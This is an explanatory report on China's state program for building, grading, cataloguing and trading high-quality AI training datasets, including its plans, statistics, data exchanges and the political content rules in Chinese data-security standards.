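# China's State Program to Build High-Quality Training Datasets for AI Models

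## What the program is and how its datasets are made and graded

China's high-quality dataset program is a state effort to build, grade and trade data for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is led by the National Data Administration (NDA), which opened in 2023 under the state planning commission. Some English-language news aggregators call the agency the "National Bureau of Statistics", which is a different body. The program took shape in 2024 and 2025, and since June 2026 it has had a national plan with goals for the end of 2028. It focuses mainly on specialist data, such as chest scans, machine logs and recordings of robot hands at work.

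A large AI model learns in stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns from a very large body of text, images or code, most of it unlabelled. In fine-tuning, developers shape its behaviour by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set, often questions paired with good answers. Data labelling means adding descriptions, answers or expert judgements to raw data so that a model can learn from it, as when a radiologist outlines a lesion on a scan.

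Developers have relied on the public web for pre-training data, and by most accounts they have already used the bulk of the good text there. The remaining data is inside firms, government agencies and machines. CCSA TC601's *高质量数据集实践指南（1.0）*, a practice guide from an industry committee on big-data standards, describes medical, legal and industrial data as rich in knowledge but isolated, poorly structured, full of privacy problems and held by owners who are reluctant to share it. Chinese developers also have less public data to start with. The guide puts open collections of images paired with text at about 5 billion pairs in English and 500 million in Chinese.

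Developers of industry models have no common measure for the data they build or buy, according to Wei Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in *国家层面首次系统部署，六大行动引爆行业高质量数据集建设* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Completeness and accuracy vary by source, and developers waste training runs on bad data. The program emphasizes grading for this reason.

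### How the program grew

In December 2023 the National Data Administration (NDA) and 16 other departments issued the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, better known as the "Data Elements X" plan, which runs from 2024 to 2026. It mainly addresses barriers that stop data from moving around in fields like farming, finance and healthcare, and one intended use of the data is training large models for particular sectors. In 2024, an official opinion on the data industry introduced the term "high-quality dataset". (In Chinese government, an "opinion" is a policy document that sets a direction for lower levels to follow.) In February 2025 the NDA brought 27 departments together to launch the work on these datasets.

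The construction guidelines followed on 28 August 2025 at a big-data trade fair, according to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Six state research bodies had compiled them under the NDA's guidance. The same month, TC609, the national standards committee for data, issued technical documents on format, classification and quality evaluation. The State Council, China's cabinet, also issued its "AI Plus" opinion (document 11 of 2025) that month, which called for AI across the whole economy and so gave the datasets a purpose.

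The NDA opened a draft national plan for public comment from 15 to 22 April 2026 and published the final version, dated 3 June, on 8 June. 第一财经's *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026) reproduces its Chinese text. The English version most readers will come across is the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated from the April draft. That draft differs from the final version in some important places.

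Most recently, officials met in Xiamen in November 2026 to review progress. *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (邱, 2026) reports their view that model companies have moved from asking whether data exists to asking whether it is suitable, sufficient and of good quality.

### Who does what

The NDA coordinates the program and leaves most of the dataset building to others. It and 26 ministries picked 72 "chain-leading" enterprises and institutions and set 140 dataset-building tasks, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A chain-leading enterprise is a large organisation at the centre of a supply chain that can get its suppliers and customers to take part. Under the final plan, such firms can form consortia to pool data, and the NDA encourages them to open the results to smaller firms in the same industry.

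Local data bureaus run their own rounds. The Shanghai data bureau (上海市数据局) invited firms and institutions in the city to propose pilot projects, with a panel of experts to choose among them. Projects already in the NDA's 2025 round could not apply. The bureau intended the pilots partly to test whether TC609's format, classification and evaluation documents work in practice.

In May 2024 the NDA named seven cities as national labelling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. Each is meant to bring labelling firms, tools and trained workers together, so that a hospital or factory can send its raw data there. That December the planning commission, the NDA and other departments set a goal for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year on average up to 2027. By the end of 2025 the seven cities had labelled over 85 petabytes (a petabyte, PB, is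 a thousand terabytes) and had helped develop 260 models. *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) puts the total at over 119 PB by the end of June 2026, with 140,000 people in labelling work, and gives a national count of 120,000 datasets.

The state mostly commissions, grades and catalogues data that others hold. The main exception is public data, the records that government bodies keep, which the NDA wants to develop further and combine with data from industry. Under the April draft, local governments would set aside money to buy data products and services, and the NDA encourages them to create special funds. Officials who follow due process would be protected from blame if an experiment fails.

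### What counts as a high-quality dataset

The official definition says a high-quality dataset must be collected and processed, be directly usable for building and training AI models, and effectively improve a model's performance. The last requirement is less expected than the others because it makes quality depend partly on the model. Even a clean dataset fails the definition if it doesn't improve a model's performance. The April draft also counted improvements in AI agents and smart devices, but the final plan mentions only model performance.

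TC609 sorts datasets by how much a person needs to know to understand them. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes the sources and sensitivity ratings. CCSA TC601 adds the kind of model each class serves.

| Class | Knowledge needed to understand it | Typical source | Sensitivity | Model it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
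| General knowledge | None beyond the ordinary | Encyclopedias, internet platforms | Low | General-purpose models |
| Industry general knowledge | Some professional background | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low | Models for a whole industry |
| Industry specialised | Deep expertise and experience on the job | An organisation's internal business and management systems | High | Models for one particular business task |

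A dataset on spacecraft fasteners, one of the cases in the CCSA TC601 guide, combines industry general knowledge with industry specialised data. Its builders gathered the general knowledge from standards, handbooks, papers and patents on the open internet about bolts and similar parts. The specialised data consists of failure records from manufacturers, test stands and fasteners in service in orbit, and the builders restrict who may see it. The whole set has only about 300 failure cases, which is tiny by the standards of web text, but a web crawler could not have found most of what makes it useful.

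The June 2026 plan covers only the two industry classes. TC609's classification also includes encyclopedias and general web text, the main material for pre-training chatbots, but the plan does not cover them.

### The six initiatives

The plan's six initiatives roughly follow the steps from creating a dataset to selling it. The supply initiative names 19 priority sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and public security. It also names five newer fields, such as embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world, as robots do. Social credit, the state's system for recording whether firms and people meet their legal and financial obligations, is one of the 19 sectors in the final text but was not in the April draft. Under this initiative, data holders are to list what they have and developers are to list what they need, so that the two can be matched.

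The NDA wants fewer people doing simple, repetitive labelling and more expert labellers, with a certification scheme for the experts and university courses for newcomers. It also plans labelling zones beyond the first seven cities. In the draft, the NDA warned localities against blindly following the trend and building low-grade copies of each other's projects, but it dropped that warning from the final text, leaving less in the plan to restrain cities from copying their neighbours' labelling hubs.

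The quality initiative covers tools, standards, testing and synthetic data, which models or simulators generate where real examples are rare or expensive. The application initiative is based on what the NDA calls the "data flywheel", in which a model in real use produces new data, which improves the next model, which attracts more use. Officials are to support this cycle with showcase projects and regular events where data owners meet model developers. The management initiative covers the national catalogue, data ethics (such as guarding against bias and the illegal collection of sensitive data) and property rights, including rules for training on copyrighted works. Under the last initiative, the NDA wants datasets to be traded on exchanges, used as collateral for loans, and perhaps priced in tokens, the small units into which a model breaks text, images or sound.

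By the end of 2028, the program should produce a batch of datasets that cover key fields and have proved themselves in application, along with a batch of typical uses, innovative data companies, skilled people, tools and standards. Neither the draft nor the final plan attaches a number to any of these targets. Since the government committed to 20 percent a year for labelling, the vagueness looks deliberate, and it will make it hard to argue in 2029 that the program missed its goals. The more demanding requirement is that the datasets must have worked in application, which can't be established by counting files.

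### One dataset, from request to sale

Officials at the Xiamen meeting described the method as four linked steps: defining the demand, governing the data, having experts label it and evaluating its quality. Practical uses are supposed to determine which datasets get built, and the results are supposed to inform the next round. The August 2025 guidelines divide the same method into six processes, from data requirements to model validation.

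Beijing's economy and information technology bureau publishes lists of datasets that AI developers are looking for. The March 2026 list, *高质量数据集需求清单*, has 80 entries. The fifth is for data on dexterous manipulation (fine handwork by a robot) in factories, homes and laboratories. The developer wants the joint positions of the robot's hand and arm, colour video, point clouds (three-dimensional maps of measured points) and touch readings. Every stream must be sampled at least 30 times a second, and the sensors' timestamps must agree to within 16 milliseconds.

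At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so that last tolerance is about half a frame. With a larger error, software could match the moment a finger touches a cup to the wrong frame, and a model would learn that contact happens slightly earlier or later than it does.

Nobody can scrape such data from the web, so people have to record it, usually by steering a robot remotely while its sensors run. One request in the June 2026 list, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), is for recordings from one model of robot arm. It explicitly excludes web-crawled material and accepts only sessions on the physical machine. The NDA also encourages simulation to increase the supply. After recording, engineers preprocess the data by discarding broken or blurred footage, synchronizing timestamps and masking faces.

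Labellers then annotate the data. Requests for robot data in the June list call for the start and end time of each task, the point where the gripper takes hold, the stage of the action, and whether the attempt succeeded. The success label matters because a failed grasp is useful for training only if it is marked as a failure, and otherwise harms the model. One developer asks for 98.5 percent labelling accuracy after first labelling, review and spot checks, and another asks for 99 percent.

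Software does a growing share of the labelling and checking. The NDA promotes having a model propose labels for people to correct, or having a model check labels made by people. CCSA TC601's guide describes a set of about 20,000 chest CT cases that China Unicom, a state telecoms company, built with a Beijing hospital. Automatic pre-labelling cut the time per case from three or four hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. Blind double labelling showed agreement of over 95 percent, and experts who reviewed a tenth of the cases found over 98 percent of the labels correct.

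#### The two-part test

The finished dataset is then graded in two parts, a method the NDA calls "data quality validation + model application feedback".

In the first half, the static evaluation, testers examine the data itself. They check traditional properties such as completeness, accuracy and consistency. They also check some that matter particularly for AI: whether the examples are diverse, the sources genuine and the content lawful, and whether anyone has planted a backdoor. (TC609 also counts a "correct viewpoint" as a mark of quality.) For the robot recordings, testers can measure much of this by counting missing frames, comparing timestamps and relabeling a sample. Industry bodies are writing their own criteria for such cases, including a draft standard for humanoid robots from the Shanghai AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会), *人形机器人数据集质量评价* (2025).

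In the second half, the dynamic evaluation, testers try the data out in a model. They take a baseline model and a fixed set of test tasks, record the score, train the model on the new dataset and run the tasks again. What the dataset earns is the difference:

gain = score after training on the dataset − baseline score

For example, if a robot succeeded in 60 of 100 test grasps before training on the dataset and 75 after, the gain would be 15 points. The data checks and the performance test catch different faults. Error-free recordings of a movement the robot has already mastered would pass the data checks but would not improve its performance.

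The gain depends on the baseline as well as the data. Recordings that help a weak model may do nothing for a strong one, and a supplier that picks both the model and the tasks can make its dataset look better than it is. CCSA TC601 therefore calls for a common test platform with uniform criteria and tools. The NDA's June plan also calls for evaluations to be recognized nationwide, so that a dataset graded in Chengdu doesn't have to be tested again in Shanghai. The chest CT set illustrates the need for common testing. The guide reports accuracy above 99.99 percent for the tuberculosis model built on it, but the case write-up describes neither a test set nor a baseline, so readers can't tell how much the data contributed.

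The national standard for grading datasets had not yet appeared by early July 2026. TC609's documents of August 2025 are technical documents, a step below national standards. In *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, the official guide to data standards, the government undertook to write or revise at least 30 national standards by the end of 2026, including some on training datasets. On 3 July 2026 the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, told a forum in Beijing that the agency would speed up the national standards on dataset format, quality evaluation and labelling (张, 2026, *国家数据局局长刘烈宏：将加快出台高质量数据集格式要求、质量评测、数据标注等国家标准*). Once issued, the grading standard could strongly influence suppliers that want public contracts, because the final plan, unlike the draft, provides for citing such standards in industrial policy, government procurement and tenders.

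#### Catalogue and exchange

Once the robot dataset has been graded, its owner can list it on the National Dataset Management Service Platform, which began a trial run on 29 April 2026. The National Data Development Research Institute built and operates the platform under the NDA's guidance. Suppliers can publish datasets there and have them evaluated, and users can search for them. Government data authorities can manage catalogues and see which datasets are under construction.

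Hoffman describes the platform as a way to aggregate data from across government agencies for model training. The plan calls for a narrower national system that is "physically distributed, logically centralized" and connects information about datasets, such as catalogue entries, supply and demand. Under that design, the robot recordings can stay on the owner's servers while anyone with access to the catalogue can learn that they exist.

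Datasets are usually sold through a data exchange, a state-supervised marketplace that verifies its participants and logs transactions. The first opened in Guiyang in 2014. CCSA TC601 counted 475 datasets for large models, covering 32 industries, on offer at Beijing's exchange. In the simplest deal, the buyer gets a copy of the files. The NDA would like the trade to move on to subscriptions, custom orders and live connections that let the buyer's software request data as needed. Instead of selling their data, owners can also swap it for another firm's data or a trained model.

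## The economic case, and the doubt that the datasets are used

In April 2020 China's leadership added data to its official list of factors of production, the basic inputs of an economy, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The date comes from *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff study from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The NDA's case for the dataset program starts from that decision. It argues that if data is an input like land, then data nobody can reach is an idle resource, and bringing it into use is a proper job for the state.

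In one respect the case is stronger for data than for land, because any number of firms can train on the same machine logs without using them up, while a field grows one crop at a time. But the firm that holds the logs has little reason to share them, since it would have to pay for expensive cleaning and labelling before knowing whether anyone will buy. Lu Chuncong of the China Academy of Industrial Internet says in the Securities Times (证券时报) report *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”* that such groundwork takes most of the spending in many factory AI projects. Buyers hold back too, because they can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen all of it they have less reason to pay.

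The National Data Administration (NDA) thinks the state can get a data market started. Standards and common tests would let buyers judge a dataset without first taking a copy. Pilots show hesitant firms that others have taken part without harm, and procurement supplies the first customers. In its April draft, the NDA asked government departments, state-owned enterprises and model companies to take the lead in buying data and to budget for it, and it kept that passage in the final plan. It hopes that regular purchases by large buyers will establish a going price and get other firms into the habit of paying.

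It is hard to establish how much public money supports the program. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the June plan as state aid of an unspecified kind and as "likely harmful", the database's label for measures that probably disadvantage foreign firms. Some of the money is local. *赋能千行百业 高质量数据集供需对接活动在厦举办* (翁, 2026) reports that Xiamen offers up to RMB 5 million (about $740,000) for a good dataset project.

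### The data flywheel

Subsidies and first orders can start a market but can't run it forever. The NDA expects the "data flywheel" to take over. As People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) explains it, scenarios call for data, data improves models, models make applications possible, and applications produce value. ("Scenario" in Chinese policy language means a concrete setting in which AI has a job to do.) A factory that welds battery casings and wants to catch bad welds might go round the loop like this:

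1. The factory decides which flaws the model must catch. That settles what to collect: close-up pictures of welds, with plenty of bad ones among them.
2. Cameras on the line take the pictures, and experienced inspectors mark the flaws.
3. A developer trains a model on the marked pictures and installs it on the line.
4. The model flags suspect welds, and inspectors confirm or overrule it. Every correction is a new labelled example, drawn from the cases the model finds hard.
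5. The factory scraps fewer casings, and the savings pay for a better model. Other lines then want it too, and they bring in pictures of their own.

The fourth step is the most delicate because people have to record the corrections and keep checking a sample of the welds that the model passed. Otherwise, the flaws it misses never enter the data, and the next model misses them too.

The new data also appears wherever the model is used. If the factory sells its pictures on an exchange, the buyer collects the later corrections and the factory gets only the fee. The loop therefore works best inside one firm or among partners with a contract, which is a decent argument for the NDA's consortia around chain-leading enterprises but a weaker one for an open market. According to the Commission's staff, companies already see their accumulated records as part of a cycle in which business produces data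 and data improves decisions, and they decline to sell for that reason.

The industry ministry and the NDA want a working cycle of data, models and applications in industry by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). Under the national plan, the wider cycle should have "basically" formed by the end of 2028.

### Factories and robots

The Commission's staff make a more specific argument for taking the program seriously, in a warning to Congress. They argue that as good public text runs out, the advantage goes to whoever holds data from firms and machines. China has an enormous manufacturing base and many installed robots. As factories and warehouses add more robots, they produce records that firms can package and sell to improve performance elsewhere. China also has state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and other places where people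 train robots, and the online retailer JD has opened a data exchange for embodied AI.

Chinese officials often cite large numbers to illustrate the potential. Lu, in 证券时报, says a typical medium-sized smart factory has 1,200 to 1,500 points where people, machines, materials and processes connect and generate data, and that China has more than six million manufacturing firms. Most of those firms don't run a medium-sized smart factory, so multiplying the two figures would be a mistake. Lu also says the use of this data is still at an early stage.

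Another reason for caution about the robots is that an arm repeating one programmed weld all day produces a lot of data, but nearly all of it is the same, and a general-purpose robot would learn little from it. Beijing's June list of developers' requests, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, opens with a request for first-person video of hands handling objects, filmed at assembly benches, in warehouses, in shops and at home. Other entries ask for sessions in which a person steers the robot. Factories already hold almost none of this data. China may well have an edge here, but it would come more from having many workplaces to film in and many people to do the recording than from the logs of robots already installed.

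### Where the trade takes place

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from the same Commission study. Estimates put China's data market above RMB 200 billion a year (about $30 billion). In 2023, data exchanges traded RMB 5 billion in Shenzhen, 2 billion each in Guiyang and Beijing, and 1.1 billion in Shanghai, which together is about 5 percent of the market. Firms make the great majority of deals directly with each other.

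The staff also report that the exchanges' share of data transactions rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. If that were a share of value, the exchanges would have handled about RMB 40 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the trading figures. The 20 percent figure includes deals that the parties only registered with an exchange, which probably explains much of the gap. The trading figures are also unreliable. Research institutes and the press publish them piecemeal, some of them conflict, and it is often unclear whether they cover a year or an exchange's whole history.

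What the exchanges offer is often poor. The staff describe listings on local exchanges as often duplicative and low in quality, and they cite a finding that 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. Poor listings put off buyers, and without buyers there is little reason to list anything good. At Guiyang, government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold as of 2023. The private technology giants, which hold some of the best data in the country, have largely stayed away. They regard their data as a competitive advantage, they doubt the exchanges' services, and they remember the crackdown on their industry that began in 2020. (A state-run exchange also makes their data easier for officials to reach.)

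Financing based on datasets has developed faster than the trade in them. In June 2026, the NDA's plan encouraged owners to turn datasets into securities. That same month, regulators stopped approving new securities backed by data assets because underwriting was questionable and many local-government borrowers were using the securities to get around debt limits.

Data can be used for training without being traded on an exchange. An exchange's figures don't include scans that a hospital sells to a software firm under a private contract, or a carmaker's own recordings that it uses for training. The exchanges' weak results count against the NDA's chosen marketplace, but they don't prove that the data goes unused or show how much training happens elsewhere.

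### Who may sell, and who may copy

A seller needs to know that it has the right to sell its data, but Chinese policy avoids the question of ownership. It sets out separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to put data products on the market. The Commission's staff compare this to urban land, which the state owns and leases out. The approach lets trade begin before anyone has settled who owns what, but it leaves room for dispute. If a machine maker collects logs from equipment in a customer's factory, for example, the maker collected the data and the factory's work produced it, so each has a plausible claim to the proceeds. In practice the money tends to go to the firm that collects or processes the data, and even that firm can't be sure the arrangement will last. In July 2026 the NDA published trial rules for registering data rights. Reviewers examine how an applicant gathered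 or processed the data and then confirm its rights, which should help in clear cases.

The National Data Administration changed its position on copyright between April and June. Its draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" and to explore flexible regulation of the training stage. Fair use lets a developer copy a work without asking or paying, so a wider exception would have made training data cheaper. The final plan omits that proposal and calls instead for the "orderly" use of copyrighted works in training, with better rules for licensing and revenue sharing. A developer would then need permission and would probably have to pay.

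Trivium China, a policy research firm, suggests in *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI data, and the draft and final texts fit that reading. The NDA also cut back some other promises. For example, the draft's "demonstration projects" for AI agents became "typical cases" in the final version. But the NDA also added a mechanism for moving datasets across borders and strengthened the role of standards in public purchasing, so "less ambitious" is a fair description of the copyright clause but doubtful for the plan as a whole.

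The retreat also brings the NDA closer to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the separate regulator of online content and generative AI services. A standard from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee on the CAC's side, restricts the use of unlicensed works in training data. With a wider exception in the national plan, one part of the state would have encouraged a practice that another discouraged. That conflict may have caused the change, but this is a guess. The change more clearly burdens developers, because licences are slow to negotiate and a developer that needs a million articles has to find many owners.

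### The NDA's reply

Officials have accepted part of the criticism. The better answer to complaints about duplicate datasets is the statement from the Xiamen meeting that model companies now care about fit and quality. 邱 reports that officials there also told dataset builders to start with what AI developers need, and to use China's many real working settings to produce better data and then better models. The April draft's warning against copycat projects was a weak answer because it applied only to the new labelling zones, even before the NDA cut it from that passage.

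That comes close to conceding that quantity was the wrong goal. The regular progress announcements, however, still lead with quantity.

### What the official totals can show

The NDA put the national total at 35,000 datasets and 400 PB in June 2025. Later figures come from state media. *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB* (王, 2025) gives the figures for September, 高 those for December, Xinhua those for March 2026, and *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (Xinhua, 2026) those for June 2026. Most are rounded and given as "over" some number, so the sums in the last two columns are approximate.

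| End of | Datasets | Total volume | Average size | Added since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 PB | 11 TB | |
| September 2025 | not given | 500 PB | | 100 PB |
| December 2025 | 100,000 | 890 PB | 9 TB | 390 PB |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 PB | 8 TB | 70 PB |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 PB | 13 TB | 605 PB |

The growth is very uneven. In the first quarter of 2026, the count rose by 16,000 datasets and the volume by about 70 PB, or about 4 terabytes per new dataset. In the second quarter, the count rose by only about 4,000 but the volume rose by about 605 PB, or roughly 150 terabytes per new dataset. Builders are unlikely to have started making datasets 35 times larger within one quarter. A few very large collections, such as satellite images or driving video, may have entered the count. Owners may also have relabelled old archives as high-quality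 datasets, or existing datasets may have grown. The announcements include no explanation.

Most of this volume also cannot be text that is ready for training. A very large pre-training corpus of 20 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes, at about four bytes a token. The June total would hold nearly 20,000 such corpora, far more good text than exists. The announcements give no breakdown by type, so this inference rests on size alone, but it is a safe one. The bulk must be video, images, sensor recordings, scientific data or material that still needs processing. The NDA's own comparison, 547 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China, is misleading because it makes people think of books.

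Datasets made up largely of video would suit a program aimed at factories and robots. Thirteen terabytes, the average size of a dataset in June, is enough for about 5,800 hours of ordinary high-definition video. But size is a poor guide to usefulness. China Unicom's 20,000 chest CT cases would take up about 3 terabytes if each scan has 300 slices of half a megabyte. The spacecraft-fastener dataset, with about 300 failures, would take up very little space.

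It is also doubtful that all the datasets meet the official definition, which requires each one to have been shown to improve a model. Between June and December 2025 the national count rose by 65,000, or about 350 datasets a day, when China had no national standard for grading them. It is very hard to believe that anyone ran that many trials. Local plans suggest a much stricter idea of what counts as a dataset. Shandong, one of China's most populous provinces, aims for a total of 50 high-quality datasets by the end of 2027, according to Xinhua. That target is implausibly low if Shandong's officials are counting the same kind of thing as the NDA. More likely, the 120,000 includes many datasets that no official selected and nobody tested in a model.

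Labelling is a somewhat firmer measure because it requires people. 王 reports that by September 2025 the seven labelling cities had 362 labelling firms, 85,000 workers and RMB 16.3 billion in related output. The workforce has grown a good deal since then. But the labelled volume is growing far more slowly than the national total. It rose by only about 34 PB in the first half of 2026, while the national total rose by 675 PB. The seven cities' 119 PB is less than 8 percent of the national total. Other places label data too, and much pre-training data needs no labels, so the remaining data isn't necessarily worthless.

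### Who uses the datasets

The most direct official evidence of use is still the 260 models that the labelling cities helped to develop, and 高 names none of them. Neither 高's account nor the mid-2026 figures from 吴 and 刘 include a customer, a price or a test score. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's best-known general-purpose models, do not appear in either source as buyers or users.

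Their absence is weak evidence, since AI companies everywhere say little about their training data. It is also fairly unsurprising given the program's design. A general chatbot needs broad text and code, along with expert answers to hard questions, while the NDA's plan concentrates on data for particular industries. The more likely customers are manufacturers, hospitals and software firms that build a model for one kind of work.

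At a matchmaking event in Xiamen on 11 November 2026, ten suppliers pitched datasets, including a cancer hospital, a bus maker and a broadcaster. Stalls offered data on the stone trade and the sounds of industrial machinery. Four organisations presented their needs, including the battery maker CATL, the photo-app company Meitu and an AI research institute in Wuhan. 翁 reports several rounds of practical discussion but no signed deal. Still, the event shows that real companies want data. Beijing's request lists show the same, though they describe the data wanted without identifying who asked for it.

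The datasets most likely to be used are those whose builders need them for their own models. One Xiamen project on the national pilot list is a dataset for a model specialising in ships and marine engineering. Its builder has an obvious reason to train on it, even if nobody else buys a copy. Projects like this could make the program worthwhile even if few datasets are sold on the exchanges, although outsiders would have trouble telling a dataset in daily use from one built for the subsidy.

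The national platform should eventually make that easier. After a month of trial operation, it had certified 516 organisations and published 1,350 datasets, according to Xinhua. That is about 1 percent of the datasets the NDA says exist, but it is too early to judge the platform by that share. Sales are further off. In July 2026, 吴 and 刘 still described paid use of the datasets as something the NDA planned to introduce.

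## Political rules on what training data may contain

Hoffman argues in her Jamestown analysis that officials judge the quality of these datasets on both political and technical grounds, and that the program serves the Communist Party's control of society as well as the economy. Her argument covers what a dataset may contain and how easily the state can find and access the data.

### Politics in the definition of quality

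The formal definition of a high-quality dataset is technical, but Hoffman notes that official guidance from August 2025 also describes quality along five dimensions, which she translates as "large" scale, "robust" security, "correct" viewpoint, "good" results and "wide" application. In Party language, a correct viewpoint is one that agrees with the Party's. A dataset of well-labelled essays on Chinese history could therefore train an excellent model and still fall short because of the opinions in the essays.

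Hoffman also cites a compliance clause in TC609's rules for evaluating datasets. The clause bars content that violates core socialist values, an official list of twelve values from prosperity to friendliness. It also bars discriminatory content, commercial violations and anything that infringes other people's rights. She concludes that the elements of control are "embedded subtly in the definition of quality data".

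This would be an efficient way to censor, because a labelling firm that wants a good grade would remove the offending text itself before anyone trains a model, and a developer that trusts the grade would never see what was removed. If the coming national standard keeps TC609's clause and public tenders cite it, as the NDA wants, a supplier could lose a contract over the opinions in its data.

The "correct" viewpoint criterion is weaker evidence than the compliance clause. Hoffman cites the NDA's construction guidelines for the five dimensions, but SESEC describes those guidelines as a "reference pathway", and that is far from a rule with penalties. She also quotes no test for whether a viewpoint is correct. An evaluator can apply the compliance clause because it names kinds of content to exclude, but TC609 did not originate it.

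### The rules on the cyberspace regulator's side

The clause repeats, in the same order, four headings from a list of risks that TC260 circulated 17 months earlier. The list is in an appendix to the March 2024 draft of a standard on training data, available in English from CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). In Chinese, the four phrases Hoffman quotes match the headings in TC260's final list character for character, so TC609 almost certainly copied them.

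TC260's work became two national standards, which the Standardization Administration of China published in April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers training data. GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), covers services and now contains the list of risks. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second, so some of the companies that have to pass the tests helped write them.

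The list has 29 risks that apply to training data:

| Heading | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violates core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the country's image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, "false and harmful" information |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
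| Infringes others' rights | 7 | Damaging someone's health, reputation or privacy |

Developers in most countries try to filter out much of this content, but the distinctive entries are in the first row. An accurate report on a failed dam or a protest can harm the country's image, and the phrase "false and harmful" gives officials wide discretion to decide what is false. GB/T 45654 lists two further risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content, for services in sensitive fields such as medical information.

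#### The checks, step by step

Taken together, the two standards give a provider this sequence for pre-training data:

1. **Sample the source.** A source is a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset. The provider takes a random sample before collecting anything, and if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or harmful", meaning that it falls under the 29 risks, the source is off limits. The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit.
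2. **Record the origin.** For a website, the provider keeps the address. For data from another organisation, it keeps the dataset's name and the contract or licence. For users' own input, it keeps a record of their consent.
3. **Mix the sources.** Each type of data needs at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1 percent. A provider that trains on foreign data must put a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. The standards give no figure for that.
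4. **Filter everything.** The provider runs all of the data through keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories) and human spot checks, takes out the illegal or harmful material and records what it did.
5. **Check permissions.** Personal information needs consent or another legal basis, and data with a known copyright problem may not go into training.
6. **Test what is left.** People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 percent must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and there the pass mark is 98 percent.

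The March 2024 draft already had the last two pass marks, but TC260 added the 5 percent limit on sources and the rule about mixing in domestic data before the text became final.

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it at least once a week. It needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so providers choose most of the list themselves. The weekly update matters more than the size, because it lets providers add a new scandal or a new nickname for a leader within days.

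A pass mark of 96 percent allows up to 160 of the 4,000 sampled items to be bad. The sample measures the overall share of bad material to within about half a percentage point, but it is almost no use for finding rare material. If one document in a million discusses a forbidden event, the chance that one appears among the 4,000 is about 0.4 percent. The keyword lists and classifiers, which run over all the data, have to remove such documents.

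The rules for fine-tuning data are stricter. No known risks should remain after filtering. If a spot check of ordinary labelled data finds illegal or harmful content, the provider must discard the whole batch. The Standardization Administration also asks providers to align models using data that fits "human values or ethics", and that passage does not mention socialist values. A separate check for value alignment is recommended but not required.

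GB/T 45654 adds tests of the finished model. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a bank of test questions must be free of the listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by having the model refuse every political question.

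### A news archive and a turbine log

Suppose a company is building a public chatbot that can also answer engineers' questions. It wants 100,000 articles from a news site and 100,000 entries from a wind farm's maintenance log, which records temperatures, vibration and repairs. Both sets of data go through the same checks.

| Check | News archive | Turbine log |
|---|---|---|
| Right to collect | The company must stay away if the site blocks crawlers | The company needs a contract and the wind farm's assurances about the data's origin, quality and safety |
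| Sample of the source | Above 5 percent, the whole archive is lost | Passes |
| Keywords | Articles with listed names, dates or slogans go | A note about an explosion in a gearbox may set off an alarm |
| Classifier | Attacks on the leadership that use no listed word go, and so do gory crime reports | Nothing goes |
| Permissions | Unlicensed articles go, along with private details that nobody agreed to release | Technicians' names and phone numbers go, unless they agreed |

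Sampling the source is the bluntest of these checks. If 4 percent of the articles in an archive of 100,000 are a problem, the company can keep the archive and filter out about 4,000 articles. If the figure is 6 percent, it loses the whole archive, including harmless articles such as football results. A foreign newspaper that reports regularly on Chinese politics could easily exceed the limit, while a publication that mostly covers golf would not. The rule therefore determines which publications a model can learn from, and this probably matters more than the removal of individual articles.

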